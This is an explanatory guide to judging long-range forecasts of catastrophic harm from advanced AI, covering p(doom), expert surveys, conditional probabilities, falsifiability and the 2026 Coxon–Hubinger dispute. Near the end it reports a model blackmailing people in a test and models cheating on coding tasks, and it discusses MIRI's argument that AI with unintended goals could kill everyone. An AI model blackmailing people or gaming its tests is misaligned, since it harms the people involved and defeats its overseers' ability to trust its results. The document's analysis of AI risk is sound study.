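# How to assess long-range forecasts of catastrophic harm from advanced AI

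## What these forecasts are and why they are hard to judge

A long-range forecast of catastrophic harm from advanced AI is an estimate of how likely AI systems are to cause a catastrophe years or decades from now. A catastrophe here is an event that kills a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People in the field informally call their own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some people use the term only for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

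The estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says any estimate is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 this disagreement reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several researchers at Anthropic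 and OpenAI backed the warning and that a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

Other critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Scribner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, giving an estimate of 10% to 20% and also telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

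Most of the people who have to judge these figures do not produce them. Campaigners ask legislators and officials for a slowdown, which lowers the pace of frontier AI development, or for a pause, which stops a defined part of it for a time or until a condition is met. Research funders must decide how much to spend on safety, and scientists must decide whether to change fields. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He also calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. An estimate of that cut that is a hundred times too high would overstate the expected benefit by the same factor.

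### Forms of forecast

The simplest form of forecast is a single stated probability, such as Hubinger's. It is easy to repeat but gives a reader almost nothing to inspect, because it doesn't include the forecaster's reasons.

An expert survey puts one question to many people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so a headline could accurately give either 5% or 16% as the result. Kauk then put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. He thinks these are unlikely to be independent judgments, because the models probably reproduce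 what is in their training data, including published polls of experts. Agreement among the models therefore adds little to the human survey.

In a forecasting tournament, participants state probabilities, argue with one another and revise their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known example in 2022. Its 169 participants included AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two). In a newer variant, AI systems make the forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

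Some forecasters show more of their reasoning. They may divide the argument for catastrophe into a chain of premises, assign each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did with six premises in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Or they may build a quantitative model. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by estimating when the computing power available for training AI will match a benchmark such as the capacity of the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, gives the model's original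 median as about 2050 and notes that newer trend data move the central estimate to around 2030. The model does not estimate whether catastrophe follows AGI, so a forecaster who uses it to predict catastrophe has to add the rest of the argument.

A scenario forecast is a story of how and when events could unfold, and it contains many separate predictions. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the most prominent example.

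### Basic concepts

The word "probability" has two meanings, and much of the quarrel over p(doom) comes from mixing them. A probability can be a frequency, like the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on over a century of aviation records. It can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is, given what that person knows. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes subjective probabilities this way and recommends that assessors also describe the knowledge behind them and how strong it is. Every p(doom) is a degree of belief, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating one.

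These forecasts are degrees of belief, which can be consistent or inconsistent, and can be revised in light of evidence or held regardless of it. Shendruk's conclusion that the numbers are worthless goes too far, because the same argument would rule out giving odds on any event that has not happened before, which defence planners do routinely. But the forecasts lack the authority of figures counted from past cases, so it is a mistake to read an alignment researcher's "10%" as if it were a crash statistic.

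A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. If C stands for catastrophe and A for the arrival of AGI by 2040, then:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

Two forecasters can agree about how dangerous AGI is and still report very different overall probabilities of catastrophe, or p(doom). Suppose both give catastrophe a 20% chance if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 1% chance if it does not. If one thinks arrival by 2040 has a 50% chance, her p(doom) is 10.5%. If the other thinks it has a 10% chance, his is 2.9%. A list of p(doom) values would not show that they disagree only about whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

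Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is the frequency of an event in comparable cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines a friend estimating the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years without one. The friend admits ignorance and guesses 5%. The geological estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ignorance about an event is no reason to think it either fairly likely or impossible.

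Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of many events, about one in ten of them will happen. An assessor can't establish calibration from a single forecast and needs a long series of questions with known outcomes. The assessor grades the forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards probabilities close to what happened.

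The economist Frank Knight drew the remaining distinction in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds, as a fire insurer does from past claims, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Policy analysts now speak of deep uncertainty when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit this description well. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. These people disagree about whether current methods will scale to AGI and how fast capabilities would grow afterwards. More data of the same kind may not settle such questions, because the parties use different models to interpret it.

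### Why ordinary checking fails

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a way to hold vague experts to account. In Harford's summary, the method is to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to test this way for several reasons.

Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate. Titotal tests whether smaller disasters could supply one, using terrorism, where the data are unusually good. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, the extension covers another seven, and a slight bend in the curve would change the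 answer a thousandfold. The problem is worse for AI, because it has caused few deaths so far, and those involved today's systems, whereas the forecasts are about future ones.

When there is no observed frequency to base an estimate on, the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey of 912 college graduates, quoted by titotal, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. At least one of those answers is very wrong, and nothing in the survey indicates which. AI researchers may be less easily swayed than the public, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of any figure given without its reasoning.

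The long horizon is another difficulty, because nobody will get feedback on a forecast for 2100 in time to improve. Waiting for firm science also has risks. Cotra (2026) notes in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, perhaps eighty years before a scientific consensus formed. AI changes faster than researchers can measure it. Cotra cites a trial by the evaluation group METR, which found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to test late-2025 tools, the trial design no longer worked because participants dropped out or changed their tasks rather than risk working without AI.

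If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to score it. People can only ever record survival, which carries little information. Suppose an alarmed forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and a calm one gives it 1%. Humanity then survives the decade, an outcome that had a 90% chance on the alarmed view and a 99% chance on the calm view. The likelihood ratio, found by dividing the second probability by the first, is 1.1. A reader who began evenly divided between the two forecasters would now favour the calm one by about 52 to 48. Forecasts of loss of control are also hard to score, even though people may survive it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a failure to recover within a finite period does not establish that the loss is permanent.

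Finally, the forecast may change what people do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the whole industry planned around. Confident predictions of AGI can likewise hasten it by attracting money and talent. A warning can have the opposite effect. If governments respond to a 10% forecast with strict controls and nothing terrible happens, the forecaster will credit the controls and critics will say there was never any danger, and the outcome will be consistent with both explanations.

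### Three tests

These forecasts can still be assessed by examining the forecast itself rather than the outcome. The same three tests apply to both alarming and reassuring claims.

Falsifiability here means that people could observe something in time that would count against the forecast. "Everyone will be dead by 2036" is falsifiable in the ordinary sense, but it can be refuted only after that date. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes unfalsifiability a central charge against extinction arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning, in which claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. The charge has as much force against a bare assurance that AI will always remain under control as it does against a bare p(doom). Either forecaster can answer it by naming indicators, meaning observable events before the catastrophe that should raise or lower the forecast.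 Candidates include how long AI systems can operate unaided and whether overseers detect hazardous behaviour early enough to respond.

Evidential grounding is what supports each step of a forecast's argument. One step may rest on experiments and the next on analogy or intuition, and strong evidence for the first does not make the second more reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even after good studies of the intermediate steps, the final estimate still depends on assumptions about transitions that nobody has observed. Weak grounding does not prove that a forecast is wrong. Cotra accepts that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but notes that Arrhenius's early arguments about global warming were speculative too.

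Forecasts are conditional on assumptions about AI progress and human action. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and that a long stagnation would change it. Few people who quote a p(doom) are as explicit about their assumptions. One person's 10% may assume that governments do nothing, while another's may assume a treaty. Officials need to know these assumptions because they can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a given policy would change the probability.

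### The order of the checks

An assessor can proceed as follows:

1. State the event, the date and the conditions, with a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened.
2. Ask what would count against the forecast, and how soon.
3. Examine the evidence behind each step.
4. Where the forecast combines several probabilities, redo the arithmetic.
5. Look at the forecaster's record on questions that have resolved.
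6. Decide how far disagreement among experts, and the ignorance they share, should move the estimate.

Reputation comes late in this order because even a distinguished record can't make up for a claim that doesn't specify what will happen and by when. In September 2026, much of the public argument began with who was speaking. Choosing a policy comes after all six checks because it also requires the break-even probability, which no forecast contains. This is the probability of catastrophe above which a measure is worth taking.

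## Stating the event, the date and the conditions

"AI could kill everyone" is too vague to be judged right or wrong until the reader specifies six things. The event is what happens, and the threshold is how large it must be to count. The cause is the part AI must play in it. The date is when the forecast closes, and the resolution criterion is the rule for deciding whether the event has happened by then. The conditions are what the forecaster assumes about AI progress and about how people respond. Two people who both say "10%" may disagree on any of these.

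### Two statements from September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X, writing that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The event and the threshold are clear, since "all" means everyone. But Coxon is reporting what other people believe, and he gives neither their probability nor his own, because "could" is true of anything with a probability above zero. The date is also a little vague, because some people count the decade as ending in December 2029 and others in December 2030.

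If this claim is taken literally, a researcher could test it now by asking staff at the AI companies what probability they give to extinction by 2030. The survey would have to be anonymous, because Coxon says executives and senior researchers are more guarded in the press than in private.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

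This is closer to a proper forecast. It has an event (AI kills all humans), a date (September 2036) and a probability that Hubinger gives as his own. However, the probability is only a minimum, so both 11% and 60% would satisfy it. Hubinger also says little about the cause. A BBC report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), notes that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves. It is still unclear whether an epidemic that terrorists designed with AI's help would count.

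The most serious gap is in the conditions. Hubinger's post does not indicate whether the 10% already allows for the chance that somebody finds a plan or that governments step in. Maxwell's summary adds the words "without proper safeguards", which are not in the post. Suppose, for example, that adequate safeguards have an even chance of arriving in time and would remove the risk completely. A 10% risk without safeguards would then mean an overall risk of 5%, while a 10% overall risk would mean a 20% risk without safeguards. An official deciding whether to require safeguards needs to know which risk Hubinger meant.

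Hubinger's forecast could be written like this so that others can judge it: "By 9 September 2036 every human being will have died, mainly because of actions by AI systems that no person intended. I give this at least 10%, allowing for the laws and safeguards I expect." This version leaves out deliberate misuse and includes expected safeguards, two choices Hubinger did not make in public. He might reject both, but he could then correct the sentence, and readers would learn what he thinks. Since nobody could check the outcome after an extinction, it would also help to have his probability for a less severe outcome that survivors could verify, such as the death of a tenth of humanity.

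Reassuring statements also need to be checked for an event, a date and conditions. Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust includes no date or probability for either event. Other reassurances are not forecasts. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, as saying that the recent cases of AI models breaking into real systems "have generally been security incidents". Dinaburg declines to predict the future, and his remark is about the break-ins of 2026, so it would be wrong to cite it as a rejection of Hubinger's estimate for 2036.

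### How a warning became a deadline

Coxon's sentence changed as other people repeated it. The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) presents the 2030 date as Coxon's own warning, although he had attributed the belief to people in the industry. It keeps the word "could" but adds a condition, that developers fail to slow down before superintelligence emerges. Chen's headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon, who had given no number. The article itself quotes both men correctly. The summary of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) changes "within the next decade", the wording in the story's first sentence, to "within the decade", which can shorten the forecast period by six years.

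Those years matter to the probability. Take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and suppose the risk is the same in every year. The chance of extinction between September 2026 and the end of 2030, a period of about 4.3 years, is then

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

So "10% by 2030" more than doubles the claim. The exaggeration is probably even larger, because Hubinger is worried about future systems and would presumably put more of the risk in the later years.

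TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) reports that a few days later Coxon put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies do not get things in check. This forecast is better than the one in his resignation thread because it has a probability, a horizon and a condition. TMZ presented it as news of how much time people have left, but a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is not a prediction of when it will happen. Coxon's figure implies that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the ten years even if the companies fail to act.

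In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro argues that adding a date to a forecast adds claims that need their own support. Someone who predicts human extinction in 2030 is claiming that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that somebody will have deployed them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will kill everyone before the year ends. A forecaster may have good evidence for the first claim and little for the rest.

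If people are alive on 1 January 2031, the deadline version will also let critics say that the insiders' prediction failed, even though Hubinger's forecast will still have more than five years to run. Coxon's original wording has the opposite problem, because survival could never refute a statement that something "could" happen.

### How much the choice of event matters

"Expert" covers a wide range of people in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. At its launch in 2025, the panel's experts were 119 people working on AI policy, the largest group, along with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

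The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Meeting either criterion is enough, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it did enough damage. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in all of 2025.

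Another question was about a far larger AI-related catastrophe, one that within five years kills more than 10% of everyone who was alive when the five years began. With today's population that means over 800 million deaths, roughly 16 million times the 50 deaths in the first question. The experts answered under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

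| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could accurately report from this survey either that experts think an AI disaster by 2050 is more likely than not, or that they put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% or 5%. The forecasts are compatible because the events have little in common. The panel most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An increase in such accidents would be good evidence for the 62% forecast, but on its own it would be little evidence of whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

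Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the median expert in the table. He gives human extinction a probability of more than 10% by 2036. Extinction would include the death of a tenth of humanity, so he must give the LEAP event at least as high a probability by that date. The median expert gives that event only 5% by 2050, even assuming rapid progress, and the experts' 10% in the rapid scenario is for 2100. Hubinger's probability is therefore more than twice the median expert's for 2050, even though it is for a much worse outcome over a much shorter period.

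The LEAP threshold also excludes a scenario in which AI systems take permanent control of the world without killing many people, which many researchers would call an existential catastrophe. It would exclude a decline that killed 1.5% of the population each year for a decade too, since no five-year period would reach 10%.

The forecast also needs to define when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI, and the panel disagreed about this. The institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any source. In the rapid scenario the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a state used AI to plan a nuclear attack, the first group might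 well count the deaths as AI-related and the second might not. The two groups could therefore give different probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe even if they expected the same war.

A written resolution criterion prevents some of these arguments. The panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds and mark the forecast as fulfilled. The Forecasting Research Institute did not mark it as fulfilled, because the criterion covered only initial release and Anthropic had already released the models. The panelists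 knew which event they were forecasting, even if some readers may think the criterion too narrow.

### How wording changes the answer

People can give different answers to questions that seem to be about the same event. The 5% median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. The question was about future AI advances in general. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

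Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are just as sensitive. In the same survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of this 69-year gap must come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time it takes to deploy a technology across the economy, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Sarma and colleagues also report that framing can move the answers by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same. If a forecaster assumes that catastrophe can only follow such machines, all of this uncertainty applies to the date of the catastrophe too.

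Errors can also enter when someone writes up a survey's results. In its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the real world, not how probable that scenario was.

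A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. One panelist might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and otherwise expect no such votes. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of colleagues to vote "rapid" anyway. Both would answer 23%, though the second gives rapid progress no chance. "Best match" is also weaker than "happens", because a world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others without containing everything in it. Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. To catch such mistakes, a reader has to find the question that respondents saw.

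### Combining scenarios

The LEAP catastrophe figures are conditional forecasts, each of which assumes a certain speed of AI progress. Getting an overall probability from them requires the probability of each scenario. If C is again catastrophe and s is any scenario, the earlier formula for AGI by 2040 becomes

P(C) = sum over all s of P(C given s) × P(s)

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Suppose there are only two. A forecaster gives catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance. The overall probability is

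0.10 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.052, or 5.2%

The answer depends heavily on the 40%, so the source of each scenario's probability matters. The 23% for rapid progress in the first LEAP report is a predicted vote share, not the probability of that scenario. The early waves also had a moderate scenario between the other two, so a full calculation needs a term for it.

The 10% and 2% in this example are the same as the experts' medians for 2100, but one can't strictly combine medians in this way. The formula holds for the beliefs of one consistent person. The expert with the median answer for rapid progress may not be the one with the median answer for slow progress, and each expert has a different view of how likely the scenarios are. Three invented experts show what can go wrong:

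| Expert | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Chance of rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2.8% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| C | 4% | 2% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 40% | 3.6% |

The medians of the first three columns are the numbers from the example, and combining them gives 5.2%. But the median of the experts' overall probabilities is 3.6%, and their mean is about 9.5%. The right procedure is to calculate each person's total before taking the median or mean. The institute followed this procedure for AI's share of catastrophic risk, calculating each respondent's ratio and then taking the median. When only the medians are available, a combined figure is a rough guide, too imprecise to justify a decimal place.

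People can also easily drop a condition altogether. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the smaller harm event would happen by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. Someone who leaves out that assumption will report a 50% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035. Multiplying the 50% by the 62% chance that the event happens by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of about 31%, again only as a rough guide.

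### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of effect

If a panel gives catastrophe one probability if governments adopt a pause and another if they do not, the difference may reflect the conditions that lead governments to pause as well as the effect of the pause itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this with face masks. A forecaster might expect more COVID-19 deaths in a country with a mask mandate than in one without, even if convinced that masks save lives, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

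The same thing can happen with AI. Imagine that the world is either dangerous or mild, with equal probability. In a dangerous world, catastrophe has a 20% chance without a pause and 10% with one. In a mild world the figures are 2% and 1%. The pause halves the risk in both. But a dangerous world produces more frightening incidents, so governments there have a 60% chance of adopting a pause, against 10% in a mild world. The conditional probabilities are then

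P(C given pause) = (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01) / 0.35 ≈ 8.7%

P(C given no pause) = (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02) / 0.65 ≈ 7.5%

Both forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other makes a policy that halves the risk look harmful. The same error can also make a pause look more effective than it is. If a pause depends on an agreement between the United States and China, it is more likely when the two already cooperate, and the risk may then be lower for reasons other than the pause.

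Karger and colleagues recommend asking about a policy that starts immediately, with everything else as it is now. Forecasters then don't have to imagine what would have led a government to act. They give one probability for the world as it stands and one for the world with the policy, and the difference between the two is an estimate of the policy's effect. The first probability already includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy later, so the researchers say a third question could assume that the government does not act immediately. This form of question is much more useful than the ordinary one for anyone who wants to use forecasts to estimate the value of a pause.

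Only one of the two worlds will exist, so nobody can score both answers. Karger and colleagues instead reward forecasters for predicting the median answer of a separate group of good forecasters. In tests on questions with known outcomes, this method produced forecasts as accurate as ordinary scoring did. But they acknowledge that it gives forecasters a reason to leave out information they think the other group lacks. If both groups share a mistaken assumption about advanced AI, forecasters will also predict the other group's median well and earn high scores.

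The gap in risk between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios may also reflect more than the speed of progress. The panelists explained it causally, saying that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress may also have governments that are less willing to regulate and fiercer competition between companies. Forcing AI to develop more slowly would not necessarily remove those dangers, so it might not reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. The institute says only that the scenarios partially identify the added risk from rapid progress.

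### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike volcanoes, AI companies and governments respond to forecasts about them, so a forecast can help make itself true. Coxon writes that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, and so think they must build advanced AI first despite the risk. If every leading company predicts that its rivals will race ahead, each has a reason to race, and the prediction comes true. Readers should be suspicious when a forecaster treats as inevitable something that the forecaster's employer or audience could decide not to do.

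A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Some LEAP panelists thought a catastrophe on the scale of 10% of humanity unlikely because smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules first. Since these low forecasts partly depend on governments responding to the smaller disasters, a government would be mistaken to treat them as a reason to do nothing.

The history of the ozone layer shows how to tell a warning that people heeded from one that was wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit the chemicals, and later phased them out almost completely. The ozone layer did not collapse, and someone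 who looked only at that outcome might conclude that the chemists had been wrong.

The rest of the evidence supports them. In 1985, before the treaty, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica every spring, and measurements from aircraft soon tied it to chlorine. The treaty dealt with the cause named in the warning, and the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere began to fall in the 1990s. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of what would have happened without the treaty. They assumed that CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The exact figure depends on the assumed growth, but the chemistry behind it had passed many tests.

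If no disaster had come even though CFC levels kept rising, or even though countries had signed the treaty and ignored it, the chemists could not have credited their warning. The same reasoning applies to AI. Coxon thinks it could help if US companies agreed on the pace of development, or if there were a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. If by 2036 nobody has adopted anything like these measures, companies have built self-improving superintelligence, and no disaster has followed, that would count heavily against his view, and he could not explain the outcome by saying that people had listened. If instead a strict agreement had stopped anyone from building such systems, survival would be very weak evidence about how dangerous they would have been.

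AI forecasters have no science like atmospheric chemistry for calculating what a policy prevented, so they need to state beforehand how action would change their forecasts. They can publish one probability that assumes nobody acts and another that allows for the responses they expect, and say which measures would justify moving from the first to the second.

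## Asking what would count against the forecast

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. If it fits all of them, nobody could ever find out that it was wrong. "All swans are white" passes his test because one black swan would refute it.

A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 is consistent with either outcome, because it treats catastrophe as unlikely but possible.

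Popper saw that this was a problem for probabilities in general and proposed that scientists agree to treat a very improbable result as a refutation. This works when there are many cases to count, but nobody can make such a count for advanced AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a calculation by John Graunt, a London merchant, who found from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat his calculation, and the records of a few hundred births would have cast serious doubt on a rival figure of 10 in 100.

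A more workable test is whether the forecast and a rival give different odds for something people could observe before the predicted harm. If they do, checking for it will shift confidence towards one forecast without strictly refuting the other.

How much an observation supports a forecast depends on which rival forecast it is compared with. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will do most office work by 2030 and kill everyone by 2040. If AI does take over office work by 2030, that supports her forecast over one that expected AI to stagnate. It doesn't support her forecast over that of an optimist who also expected AI to do the office work but thinks prosperity will follow. Both gave the observation the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between their forecasts is 1, and the observation is no evidence about which of them is right about whether AI will kill everyone.

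### Do the arguments for doom predict anything before the end?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research non-profit, holds one of the most alarming positions in the field. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems preferences their developers did not intend and cannot predict. They conclude that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

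Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known attack on this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer, as MIRI does. They argue that a theory about how AI training works should have consequences for today's systems, and that Yudkowsky and Soares name none that could count against their theory. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They write that MIRI did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and that MIRI later said its theory had been compatible with these developments all along.

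Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book. It lists cases that they say fit a theory of "alien drives", including a model that blackmailed people in a test, models that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so a theory of "human drives" fits these cases at least as well.

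This is a good objection to the word "alien". If both theories make blackmail equally likely, blackmail can't help anyone choose between them. But a forecast of catastrophe depends on whether such behaviour is more likely in a world where AI will later kill people than in one where it won't. A powerful system with the drives of a human blackmailer could be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues' better answer is that the bad behaviour is rare and that millions of people use these systems every day without trouble.

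Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it would "most naturally predict" that people would often catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. If the theory does predict this, then observations can count against it and already have. The charge is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence than as a criticism of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could likewise suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. The comparison is of limited help, because people trust the coworker based on countless earlier cookies that poisoned nobody, and there is no such record for superintelligent AI.

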